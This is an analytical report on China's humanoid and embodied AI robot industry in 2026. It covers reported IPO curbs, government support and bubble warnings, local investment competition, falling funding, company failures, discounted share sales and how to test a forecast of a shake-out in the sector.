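On 9 September the technology news site The Information reported in *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree's Volatile Debut* that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) was making it harder for humanoid robot companies to list through "window guidance", informal advice that regulators give without publishing a rule. Companies would have to prove that they had recurring revenue and were either narrowing their losses or achieving real innovation, according to Reuters' summary of the report,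 *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree's volatile debut* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report at the time.

Twelve days later, Reuters cited its own anonymous sources, whose accounts appear in NDTV's *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*. One said humanoid listings had effectively been frozen, while another described a slowdown with no formal ban. The sources named Unitree's volatile shares as the main trigger, but said regulators were also asking whether sales to projects backed by local governments reflected independent demand. A person close to investors estimated that some companies would lose 60 to 70% of their valuations without revenue from data-collection centres.

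The CSRC has not confirmed any of this. But two news organisations reported it separately, and the questions match known weaknesses in the companies' accounts, so a slowdown is likely, though a complete freeze is not. A slowdown would also create a problem for local officials, as Tan (2026) points out in *China's robot boom hits an unexpected speed bump*. Many local governments own shares in robot companies and, like the venture funds, need a way to sell them.

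### Deep Robotics and Leju

Deep Robotics, a Hangzhou company that makes four-legged robots for industrial inspection, applied to list on the STAR Market in May 2026. In August it answered the exchange's first 15 questions with a 411-page reply. Its application was still under review in early October, while 47 other companies had theirs suspended because their accounts needed updating (Wang Chufan, 王楚凡, 2026, *云深处、博睿康等企业回复问询*). This is evidence against a complete freeze, at least for a company whose main product is not a humanoid.

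Deep Robotics' accounts would make the reported tests hard to pass. Cao Anxun (曹安浔, 2026) reports in *刚扭亏就变脸，“杭州六小龙”云深处“带伤”IPO* that the company made its first annual profit in 2025, 28.7 million yuan, then lost 8.8 million in the first half of 2026. The loss is partly seasonal, because its many state-owned customers tend to accept and pay for robots in the fourth quarter. But the average price of its main X series also fell by a fifth, from 287,500 to 228,200 yuan. Its largest customer, which provided 21% of revenue in the half-year, is developing its own competing robots.

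Leju has also filed to list, according to The Business Times. It raised nearly 1.5 billion yuan in October 2025 in what it called a pre-IPO round, as ET Net's *【ＡＩ】樂聚機器人完成近15億元Pre-IPO輪融資，IPO計劃推進中* (2025) reports. Investors included an industry fund from Shijingshan, the Beijing district where Leju co-owns a training centre.

Leju is more exposed than Deep Robotics to the regulators' questions about government-backed projects because it relies heavily on data collection for its humanoid revenue.

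## How the Chinese government promotes and restrains the sector

The cities that bought robots and invested in their makers were following national policy. The central government has named embodied AI a priority every year since 2025. Its economic planners have also warned against rushing into the field, sometimes while promising it more support in the same speech.

### Why the state wants robots

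China's ageing, shrinking population threatens its factories' supply of workers. MERICS also cites rising labour costs and the aim of keeping whole supply chains inside the country as reasons for promoting robotics. The 2026–2030 five-year plan, reproduced in HK01's *新華社發布《十五五規劃綱要》全18篇62章 全文睇清*, describes the changing population as a new problem for the economy and rivalry between the great powers as increasingly intense.

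The argument that China needs robots to relieve labour shortages is weaker than it looks. According to MERICS, youth unemployment is around 17%, and nearly 300 million migrant workers have little protection if machines replace them. A shortage of welders can coexist with a surplus of graduates, but today's humanoids do little about either problem because fewer than a fifth of them go to factories and warehouses.

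Senior officials put more stress on competition with other countries. In a November 2025 People's Daily article, Vice-Premier He Lifeng wrote that "major-country competition is competition in productive forces" (translation quoted in Bishop, 2025, *He Lifeng on New Quality Productive Forces; Measures to promote private investment*). "New quality productive forces" is President Xi Jinping's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, called these forces decisive in securing a long-term strategic advantage. 香港電台's *鄭柵潔：「十五五」時期推動量子科技及6G等成為新經濟增長點* reports that he listed embodied AI among the new sources of growth up to 2030. Reuters notes that Chinese military researchers have also studied robots for future weapons. A government with these aims may accept losses that would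 make a private investor withdraw.

### National plans and city money

The government work report, the premier's annual statement of priorities to the legislature, named embodied AI in 2025 and 2026. MERICS reports that the new five-year plan treats the field as a leading "new industry track". These documents tell ministries, state banks and local governments what Beijing would like them to support, but don't themselves give money to companies.

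The largest national fund is small compared with current investment in the sector. MERICS describes a venture capital fund and three regional funds that together have 1 trillion yuan to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies, an average of 50 billion yuan a year. By the count CAICT used, investors put 93.5 billion yuan into embodied AI alone in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the funds would supply only about a quarter of the money even if they invested only in robot companies.

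MIIT has supported innovation centres in Beijing and Shanghai that develop robots with open designs and a shared operating system, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI產業 規模逾1.2兆人民幣*. Start-ups can save money by using these instead of designing a body from scratch, but this probably also makes it easier to start more companies with similar robots.

In June 2026 MIIT and the state-assets regulator announced that 10 provinces would each have to identify at least 20 sites, or at least 200 in total, where humanoids and other AI systems could train in real work. Reuters reports that the two agencies promised preferential treatment to regions and companies with strong training programmes. Data from these sites should be better than much of what the training centres record, because a real warehouse has damaged boxes and impatient coworkers that a mock-up lacks. But a province can meet its quota even if the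 robots do very little at the sites.

Cities offer more direct help. Beijing's E-Town technology zone gives robot companies sales subsidies, free workspace, computing support and vouchers for buying data. MERICS reports that some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects. In May the components supplier Lingyi iTech opened a robot factory in E-Town four months after planning began, and a vice-president credited the local government for the speed. Lingyi wants to make 500,000 robots a year there by 2030. The research firm SAG expects worldwide sales of about that many humanoids that year, though Lingyi's target also includes other kinds of robot.

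Shenzhen wants more than 1,200 embodied AI robotics companies and an industry worth $15 billion by 2027, according to Reuters. CAICT counted 405 companies in all of China, and in November 2025 the NDRC cited a forecast that the national market would reach about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in 2030. Shenzhen is either using a much wider definition of the industry or aiming to match the 2030 national forecast three years early.

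### Why cities copy one another

A city that attracts a successful robot maker gains tax revenue, jobs and suppliers. If it doesn't compete, another city may get them. In a hypothetical example, the market has room for one large robot maker, worth 500 million yuan to the city that gets it. Each competing city must spend 100 million yuan on a site and subsidies, and all have an equal chance of getting the company.

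| Cities competing | Expected net gain for each (million yuan) | Total spending (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 4 | 25 | 400 |
| 5 | 0 | 500 |

Three cities are already competing for a company when a fourth considers joining. The fourth city can still expect to gain 25 million yuan, so joining is sensible for it. But the country then spends 400 million yuan to get a company it could have had for 100 million, and three cities have empty industrial parks.

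National support can make this worse. If a state fund pays half of each city's costs, a ninth city can still expect a small gain from competing. The nine cities and the fund would then spend a total of 900 million yuan on a prize worth 500 million.

An NDRC official described something similar to Xinhua in October, saying that some local governments had chosen identical new industries without regard to local conditions. Beijing Daily's *“防止盲目跟风”，听懂国家发改委的屡屡提醒* (2026), a commentary in the capital's official newspaper, complains that some places build industrial parks before they have an industry, while others go straight into assembling complete robots and avoid the harder core technology. It also blames officials' desire to impress their superiors with achievements.

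Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will work. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of producing a good robot company, four attempts would have a 76% chance of producing at least one, and eight would have a 94% chance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a New York think tank, told Reuters that waste in this model is "part of the discovery mechanism".

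Having more companies raises the chance of success only if their attempts differ. Eight companies that fine-tune the same open model and buy similar joints will tend to fail for the same reason, so the eighth adds little to the chance that one succeeds. CAICT's finding that most Chinese companies are reworking older foreign models therefore weakens Lee's case for this industry.

### The warnings in order

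Xi warned in March 2024 against headlong rushes and bubbles in new industries generally, 联合早报 reports. The three main official warnings since then are more specific, or come with a threat:

| Date | Issuer | Wording, translated |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2025 | NDRC | Guard against "highly duplicative products" crowding onto the market and squeezing research |
| 28 August 2026 | NDRC | "Prevent blind imitation and headlong rushes" |
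| 9 October 2026 | Party Central Committee and State Council | "Strictly pursue accountability" for major losses from headlong rushes and blind investment |

Li Chao, the NDRC's spokesperson, gave the first two at press conferences. In November 2025 she said China had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. She described their products as *chongfudu gao*, which English-language reports often translated as "highly similar" and Zhang and Woo of Reuters translated as "highly repetitive". The Chinese phrase is closer to "highly duplicative".

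Li was milder about a bubble than the headlines suggested. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called her remarks a rare official expression of concern. But Huanqiu's fuller Chinese account, *国家发展改革委:建立健全具身智能行业准入和退出机制* (2025), shows that she said every frontier industry has to balance speed against the risk of bubbles. She also called the new entrants good for innovation. Her most concrete promise was a mechanism for companies to enter and leave the industry, which could have restricted the number of makers.

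Li's August warning was more about where the industry develops than what it makes. Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026) presents it as advice to companies, but she asked for development suited to local resources and industrial strengths, which is also up to local governments. According to Yicai, she promised in the same statement more training sites, better data, common standards and help for small companies moving from prototype to mass production.

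The October guidelines cover all advanced technology, not only robots. They direct officials to avoid bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes (Reuters' translation in *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*), and strictly prohibit abusing policy in the name of new productive forces. According to 联合早报, the new element compared with Xi's 2024 warning is accountability for major losses.

The guidelines also promote the industry, so a mayor who wants to build a robot park can find support for it in the same document that contains the threat of punishment. ITHome quotes passages that call for faster development of robots, faster use of humanoids and early investment in embodied AI. The authorities want spending on such future industries to grow, with a mechanism for sharing the risk, and they support stock market listings by good technology companies.

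### What CAICT added a week later

CAICT's researchers probably did not write their report in response to the guidelines, which came out seven days earlier. Their count of companies is dated 8 October, the day before the guidelines appeared, and a survey of that length takes months.

The NDRC had already identified the crowding and the immature business models. CAICT's researchers explained more fully why customers were not buying, and added funding figures and a forecast date for the first shake-out. If JRJ's wording is accurate, CAICT also went further than the NDRC by saying that bubble risk was already building. CAICT's forecast is about the companies, while the October guidelines threaten officials who waste public money.

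Despite the bubble warning, the state still supported the sector. On 21 October the Party and government issued another policy document that listed embodied AI among the technologies China should bring to market, according to National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation”* (2026).

### Which measures bind anyone

Li's press conferences created no legal duties, and investors took little notice of the first one. UBTech's shares rose more than 4% the next day, and Bloomberg suggested that the company could benefit from consolidation. Over the following eight months, funding and valuations rose steeply and construction of training centres peaked. State bodies nearly quadrupled their purchases of humanoids and related items. The first warning may have stopped some projects, but it did not slow the sector as a whole.

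The October document is one of a category called "Opinions", which set policy direction. National Law Review explains that lawyers generally do not consider such documents directly enforceable like a law or regulation. Local officials still have good reason to take this one seriously, because the Party controls appointments and can discipline its members. But the text specifies no penalties or procedure for imposing them, as the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid points out, and the term "major losses" is vague.

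Punishing losses can also backfire. A training centre approved in 2026 may not fail until 2029, and closing it would turn it into a loss that somebody has to answer for. Another grant or robot order would delay the closure. The guidelines could therefore discourage new projects and prolong bad existing ones.

Rules on how cities attract companies would address the cause more directly. In December 2025 the NDRC said it was drafting measures on local investment promotion and had already called in some local governments over serious problems, according to ETtoday's *陸擬推「妨礙統一大市場事項清單」 規範地方經濟行為* (2025). It also threatened to refer the worst cases for punishment. By March 2026 it planned to list encouraged and prohibited practices, ET Net reports. In the example above, a ban on subsidies for relocating companies would remove much of the 100 million yuan each city spends. The rules were still plans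 in March and concern all industries.

The promised entry and exit mechanism has made less visible progress. Neither Yicai nor Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) mentions it in reporting Li's August plans. Standards could serve part of the same purpose. A draft national guide calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, and MERICS thinks MIIT's standards committee might force companies out of the market. Voluntary standards would do so only if large buyers or subsidy programmes required them.

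The reported slowdown in stock market listings, though unconfirmed, probably restrained investors more than any of these statements did, because it kept them from selling their stakes. Funding fell between August and late October, but Unitree's shares had also dropped sharply by then, so the timing is not good evidence that the October guidelines caused the decline.

### One policy or two

Support and restraint can be parts of a single policy. A government can, for example, pay for shared test sites and standards but refuse to rescue a weak robot maker. On this reading, Beijing wants many companies to try, then wants money, data and customers to go to the best of them. The October guidelines call for companies and resources in strategic industries to be more concentrated and for regions to specialise. An NDRC official told Xinhua that government should correct market failures and keep competition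 fair, but stay out of copycat projects and wasteful bidding for companies.

The details of the support fit this reading less well. Site quotas reward provinces for the number of workplaces they find, and preferential treatment for regions with strong training programmes gives every region a reason to build one. The NDRC also wants to help small companies reach mass production, although too many similar products are already reaching the market. Reuters reports that Gan Xiaobin, an MIIT official, said in July that China expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, while Counterpoint expects worldwide shipments of just over 50,000.

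Local governments that own shares in robot companies have another reason to keep them in business, because ordering 50 robots may cost a city less than writing off its stake.

The first reading fairly describes what Beijing intends, but the second better describes the incentives it has given local officials. Grants and approval from above arrive now, while punishment is uncertain and would come years later, perhaps after the official has moved to another post. Beijing could narrow this gap by paying subsidies only after a customer with no stake in the seller reorders the same robot.

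### The comparison with electric cars and solar panels

Optimists point out that China has built industries this way before. Reuters describes a pattern in which the state subsidises a strategic industry, companies build capacity early, and fierce competition drives down costs. MERICS reports that Wang Xingxing of Unitree has said "robotics is where EVs were a decade ago".

The comparison with electric cars works well for hardware. Electric cars and robots share batteries, cameras and sensors, and several carmakers now build humanoids. MERICS, citing Morgan Stanley, says China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. This helps companies such as Unitree charge less than half what foreign competitors charge. German and Japanese companies still supply 90% of some precision screws, but Chinese carmakers once relied on foreign parts too.

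The comparison with electric cars and solar power works less well for demand. Reuters argues that cars and solar power were mature industries when China expanded production, whereas humanoids are still at an early stage. The argument is stronger for solar panels than for electric cars, since early electric models had expensive batteries and a short range. But drivers already had a use for cars, and solar panels produced electricity as soon as they were connected. Subsidies lowered the price of products that were already useful, but the cheapest humanoids still cannot do a factory job.

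Supporters of the build-up reply that robots improve through use. Each robot at work can record data, and more data should produce better models, much as making more batteries taught manufacturers to make better ones. This argument is reasonable for a robot that sorts parcels all day, but it does not apply to one that stands idle in a showroom or to a training centre that keeps recording the same few tasks.

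Chinese makers of cars and panels could also sell their surplus abroad, but robot makers have already lost the American market for new humanoids. The five-year plan acknowledges that domestic demand is too weak for what the country can supply.

Even if robotics repeated the success of electric cars, batteries and solar panels, most shareholders in the 20 or so companies valued above 10 billion yuan would lose money. Beijing Daily's commentator recalls that all three earlier industries went through a phase of duplicate factories, excess capacity and shrinking profits, which was expensive to correct. Lee told Reuters that such competition had made it nearly impossible for companies to earn a profit for years before a few globally competitive ones emerged. The state could still regard the same outcome in robotics as a success, since China would have cheap robots and a few strong makers.

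## Company failures and the forecast of a shake-out

By early December 2026, robot companies were having more trouble raising money than at any time since the boom began. The press also reported company failures, but most of these companies came from an earlier boom or had run into trouble well before funding fell.

### The fall in funding

Yicai counted 185 embodied AI deals worth 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. IT Juzi's total for the first half averages 46.75 billion yuan a quarter, so funding fell by about 29%. The actual fall may be smaller, because Yicai added up only disclosed sums, while IT Juzi's total probably includes undisclosed ones.

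Two sources each give part of a second set of monthly figures. Li Man (黎曼, 2026) gives the figures for June and September in *6折具身老股，没人接*, an article about investors who cannot sell their robot shares, and UDN gives those for September and October.

| Month, 2026 | Yicai (billion yuan) | Li and UDN (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| June | – | 30.9 |
| July | 8.7 | – |
| August | 17.5 | – |
| September | 7.2 | 11.0 |
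| October | – | 10.1 |

Yicai's funding figures can't be combined with the IT Juzi figure that Chaoyong AI cites. By Yicai's count, funding fell 59% from August to September. Comparing Yicai's September figure with the IT Juzi figure for August, 31.3 billion yuan, would give a fall of 77%.

August was also unusual because the robot business of the carmaker XPeng raised $900 million in its first funding round, about a third of Yicai's total for the month.

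Between September and October the number of deals fell from 60 to 33, but the amount invested fell by only 8%, so the average deal grew from about 184 million to 306 million yuan. But very large rounds had become rare. Hu Shujuan (胡淑娟, 2026), in *机器人融资调整，部分VC“收手”了*, found at least 70 deals between the start of October and 17 November, with only two rounds of 1 billion yuan. HongShan joined 20 rounds in the first half of the year, eight in the third quarter and none in those seven weeks.

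Some of the money went to Chinese chip companies. According to UDN, they raised 11.1 billion yuan in the week from 31 October, more than embodied AI companies raised in all of October.

All these figures are somewhat out of date when they appear. Investors and founders agree on a price, the investors check the accounts, both sides sign, and the money arrives, sometimes in instalments. The company chooses when to announce the round and may combine several rounds in one announcement. Chaoyong AI reports that most of the rounds announced in October had been settled months earlier, so some of those prices date from before Unitree's shares fell. Deals that investors refused in October may not reduce the number of announced rounds until early 2027, and a recovery would also appear late.

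### How a company runs out of cash

A start-up that lives on investors' money can estimate how long it has left:

Months of cash left = cash in the bank ÷ (monthly spending − monthly receipts from customers)

Companies outside the top 20 raised about 60 million yuan each in the first half of 2026, according to disclosed sums. A company with 60 million yuan in the bank that spends 3 million a month and collects 500,000 a month from customers would run out of money in 24 months. If a new funding round takes six months to arrange, the company would have to start looking for investors within 18 months.

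Winning an order can shorten the time before the company runs out of cash. If it spends 10 million yuan on parts and labour before the customer pays, it has 20 months left instead of 24. Yi Yuqin (易玉琴, 2026) of Huxiu reports in *一批濒临死亡机器人公司的最后挣扎* that customers for automated warehouses take 9 to 18 months to accept a project, then hold back part of the price for another year or two. Even a profitable company can be short of cash. Wangyuan, which makes pool-cleaning robots, earned about 100 million yuan in 2025, but its operations brought in only about 35 million in cash.

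An investor interviewed by Gao Ze now asks whether a company could survive for two years on customers' payments alone. Few embodied AI start-ups sell enough to do so.

### Wujing Dongli

Wujing Dongli, founded in Nanjing on 11 February 2026, developed four-legged robots for power stations, petrochemical plants and mines. In June it said it had raised 110 million yuan and held nearly 1 billion yuan of orders. About half were framework agreements with state-owned companies, which need not lead to a purchase, and the rest were "reserve orders" from local markets. According to ITHome's *具身智能公司无境动力被曝停工欠薪近 800 万元* (2026), local news reported that deliveries under the framework agreements had begun. But Wujing did not launch its explosion-proof model until September, and it planned to deliver its substation robot in October.

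In late October an employee told National Business Daily that the company had stopped paying wages in August, housing fund contributions in September and social insurance in October. It owed 30 to 40 people nearly 8 million yuan, and work had stopped. The chief executive said he could not reach the person who controlled the company.

The published figures are hard to reconcile. Wujing built up 8 million yuan in unpaid wages in under three months, which implies a wage bill of at least 2.7 million yuan a month. If its other costs equalled wages, 110 million yuan would have lasted about 20 months, but the company stopped paying wages after six. Either it spent the money very quickly on something other than staff, or much of the money never arrived. Chaoyong AI notes that public information is not enough to establish how much the company received or what it did with the money.

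Wujing stopped paying wages in August, when investors were still paying record prices, so the timing doesn't support commentators' frequent claim that it was a victim of the funding drought. Wujing is better evidence of how little investors and officials could learn from an announced order book. Wujing said on its website that Nanjing supported it as a leading embodied AI company.

### Yinghe and DeepBlue

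Yinghe Robotics entered liquidation in July 2026. It had raised more than 600 million yuan and was working in five fields at once, from factory automation to medical care. In 2025 it had revenue of 4.33 million yuan and a net loss of 67 million, according to Yicai's *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (2026). A court ordered it to return 26.9 million yuan to Foshan Lighting, equal to nearly five months of losses at the 2025 rate.

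At the 2025 rate, 600 million yuan would have lasted about nine years. Yinghe entered liquidation a little over six years after it was founded, so it must have spent much faster earlier. An investor in the company has blamed high salaries and a 28-million-yuan office renovation, but nobody has independently checked those claims. Yinghe's equipment, valued at almost 50 million yuan, attracted no buyer at two court auctions in the spring.

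DeepBlue Robotics in Shanghai was part of a group that claimed a valuation of 14 billion yuan. A court accepted a liquidation case against it in May 2026, and 102 employees have confirmed claims of about 23 million yuan, mostly for wages and severance. Yicai reports that many people blame the parent company, which spread its money over too many businesses.

### What the closure counts include

The most widely repeated figure is more than 20 robot company closures between February 2025 and September 2026. TMTPost compiled it from news reports and court notices. It covers at least 11 fields and includes companies that shut down only one line of business, according to the World Journal. Li's article restates the figure as at least 20 "star" robot companies that went bankrupt, entered liquidation or stopped work.

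Chaoyong AI names eight Chinese companies alongside the count. Only one, Dataa Robotics, was clearly developing humanoids. Yinghe, which mounted robot arms on wheeled bases, is a borderline case. The others include a medical robot company and Smorobot, a maker of pool cleaners that was still in talks with creditors under court supervision and said it was operating normally. HK01 adds One Star, a humanoid start-up that was backed by the carmaker Geely and broke up less than six months after it was founded. Two or three of the nine named failures were therefore embodied AI companies, though CAICT's broad definition could include a few more. An exact number would require TMTPost's full list.

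The count almost entirely covers the period before Unitree's listing on 19 August, the high point of the boom. Dataa, DeepBlue and Yinghe were in liquidation by then, and creditors took Smorobot to court in September. UDN's *軟銀富士康曾投資！疑「暴雷」的機器人公司 僅剩1人留守* (2025) dates Dataa's first unpaid wages and layoffs to January 2024, when few investors were interested in humanoids. Dataa had raised over 5 billion yuan and was once worth 22.3 billion.

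In a more recent count, Yicai found at least 29 Chinese robotics companies, including Wujing, that had gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025. It also found that several of the best known started during earlier funding peaks, around 2017 or 2021. Yi's count of nearly 50 is larger because it covers companies worldwide over five years and includes those that are in serious trouble but still open.

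The 29 failures Yicai reported over almost two years would be only 7% of the 405 companies on CAICT's map, even if all 29 had been on it. The number of companies on the map grew in the last year of that period. The closures so far are a reminder of what happened to the previous generation of robot start-ups, but the first shake-out that CAICT forecast for the current generation has barely begun.

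### Discounted shares in private companies

When an early investor sells existing shares, the buyer's money goes to that investor, not to the company. In October the Securities Times reported asking prices of 65 to 80% of the last valuation, mostly for shares in leading companies. The investors wanted to sell because they no longer expected a listing soon, but they found few buyers.

Li's account, published a month later, suggests that the market had weakened further. Before August, shares in leading companies sold quickly at about 90% of the last valuation. By late November, one early investor had been offering shares at under 60% for two months without receiving a bid. At that price the investor would still have made four times the original stake, but investors who bought in the first half of 2026 would have taken a loss.

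Many of the sellers are funds raised between 2018 and 2021 that are reaching the end of their terms. Their backers judge them by the cash they have returned, not by gains on paper. A manager with a year left may sensibly accept 60% now rather than wait for a listing that might come in 2029. Such a sale reflects the fund's deadline as much as the condition of the robot company.

Companies can hide a lower price by selling new and old shares together. Li describes a Shenzhen start-up that was valued at 4 billion yuan and wanted to raise money at 8 billion. It sold new shares along with discounted old ones, and buyers paid an average price that valued it at about 6 billion. If half the money went on new shares at the 8 billion valuation, the old ones must have sold at a valuation of about 4.8 billion. The company could still tell the public that its valuation had not fallen.

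Share sales are scarce partly because buyers are lacking, but also because shareholders usually need the company's consent to sell. Founders preparing for a listing often refuse because they want a simple list of owners.

Gao's investor explains how a professional buyer might arrive at such a discount. The investor's firm used to assume that a robot company would list at 40 times its profit, but now assumes 25 times and takes off another 30% because private shares are hard to sell. For the same expected profit, the new valuation is 44% of the old one, so an asking price of 65% would still be too high for this firm.

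### Layoffs and mergers

Some robot companies have started to cut costs. Chaoyong AI reports layoffs, pay cuts, hiring freezes and abandoned product lines, including at a few leading companies, but gives no total. Companies that once refused funding rounds of less than 1 billion yuan will now accept 100 million.

Mergers would let investors recover some money without a listing. The investors the Securities Times interviewed expect more mergers and agree that the market does not need so many companies. Zhang Jiakang, the founder of Gengxin Capital, thinks the most likely targets are companies with one excellent component, real customers but too little funding, or a strong technical team that cannot sell. He expects the buyers to be large industrial companies and robot makers that have listed or are close to listing. Unitree, with 7.4 billion yuan in cash after its listing, could afford several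 small companies.

Price is the main obstacle to acquisitions. Cao Duowei, a partner at Heying Capital, says big technology companies will not pay the current valuations for robot makers. He expects robot makers to buy developers of world models instead. Gao believes companies valued at 6 or 7 billion yuan are in the most danger, because they can only raise money at a lower valuation, which their shareholders refuse to accept. That is plausible, but none of the failures described above clearly fits this explanation.

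The takeovers so far have done little to reduce the number of robot makers. AgiBot bought Swancor, a listed materials company, and a group led by another robot company plans to buy a struggling listed building contractor. Deals like these give a start-up a possible route to the stock market, but they do not combine robot makers. A failed company's skills can also survive without a merger. Li reports that an AI start-up hired Dataa's core team as a group.

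### The case that money is concentrating

Miao Tianyi, a partner at Puzhuo Capital, told Yicai that the boom is not over and that investors have stopped spreading money thinly and are concentrating it on the strongest teams. The larger average deal in October supports him, and so do several rounds since August:

| Company | Announced or reported | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng's robot business | August | $900 million | Not given |
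| Astribot | October | 1 billion yuan | Not given |
| Simplexity Robotics | 23 November | $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| AgiBot | 1 December | Several billion yuan | Over 60 billion yuan |

AgiBot's funding round is the best evidence of a recovery. According to UDN, the company set out in October to raise between 1 and 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion, and it seems to have raised more at a higher valuation. Global Times got the new figures from a source for *China's robotics startup AgiBot completes new round of funding* (2026), and AgiBot had not commented. The company reported nearly 2 billion yuan of revenue for the first half of 2026. If second-half revenue is the same, investors are paying about 15 times annual sales, far below the 48 times implied by October's valuation and 2025 revenue.

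The round may also delay AgiBot's listing. Hong Kong's exchange normally requires applicants that raise new money after filing to wait 120 days before listing. If AgiBot is subject to that rule and closed the round on 1 December, it cannot list before the end of March 2027.

HongShan has also returned to the sector. Six days after Hu reported that it had stopped investing there, *Jack Ma's Ant Group bets on Simplexity Robotics in China's humanoid race* (Rai, 2026) listed it among the existing investors that joined Simplexity's round.

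Other money has moved to companies that don't build humanoids. Phoenix Tech's *48小时3笔亿元融资，具身智能不交“人形税”了？* (2026) describes three funding rounds of at least 100 million yuan each on 23 and 24 November. One recipient makes robot hands, another makes a combined hand and control model, and the third makes a tennis training robot. The article argues that investors are still backing robotics but will no longer pay extra just because a machine looks human. The tennis robot fits this argument best because players buy it. The hand maker, OYMotion, supplies nearly 200 embodied AI companies, many of which need investors' money to pay for its hands.

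Yuanli Wuxian, a Hangzhou company best known for robots that charge electric cars, shows why the number of deals can mislead. Dongmu Chu (东木褚, 2026) reports in *原力无限三个月四轮融资* that the company announced four funding rounds in three months, raising nearly 1 billion yuan in August, almost 100 million in October and tens of millions in November. Its valuation is close to 10 billion yuan. But the only investor in the last round, a state-owned firm from Hangzhou, bought less than 1% of the company. A round that small can go ahead even if very few people agree with the valuation.

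Miao is right that the leading companies can still raise money, but the concentration of investment in those companies does not explain why the monthly total is about a third of what it was in June. For most of the other companies, it makes little difference whether investors have left the sector or moved to AgiBot.

### How to test the forecast

CAICT's forecast, which runs out in October 2029 at the latest, needs a measurable threshold. The map of 405 companies is a fair starting point, but comparing totals would not be enough. If 120 companies closed and 100 new ones opened, the total would fall only to 385 despite a very severe shake-out. Following the original 405 by name would be better.

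The forecast could reasonably be counted as correct if a quarter of the companies, about 100, close, merge or are sold by October 2029. Many of those 100 should have raised money in 2025 or 2026, rather than being left over from earlier booms. The forecast will have failed if more than 90% of the companies are still operating independently by then, or if new companies are still entering faster than old ones leave. Any result in between would be open to argument.

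Court records appear too late to test the forecast. Dataa began missing wages in January 2024, and a court accepted its liquidation case 21 months later, in October 2025. The start-up in the cash example above had enough money in mid-2026 to last 24 months, so it would run out in mid-2028. With the same delay, its case would reach court in early 2030, after the period the forecast covers. Unpaid wages, halted production and cancelled social insurance would show up much sooner.

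On those measures, CAICT's timing looks reasonable for smaller companies, if investors stay cautious. The 20 best-funded companies raised an average of 2.75 billion yuan each in the first half of 2026 and could last well beyond 2029. Weak companies could also survive if cities place new orders or a breakthrough in robot AI brings investors back. One venture investor told Li that his firm will make no new investments in embodied AI at least until OpenAI releases GPT-7. If GPT-7 handles objects as well as Wang Xingxing hopes, companies that would have closed in 2028 may raise enough money to operate for another two years.
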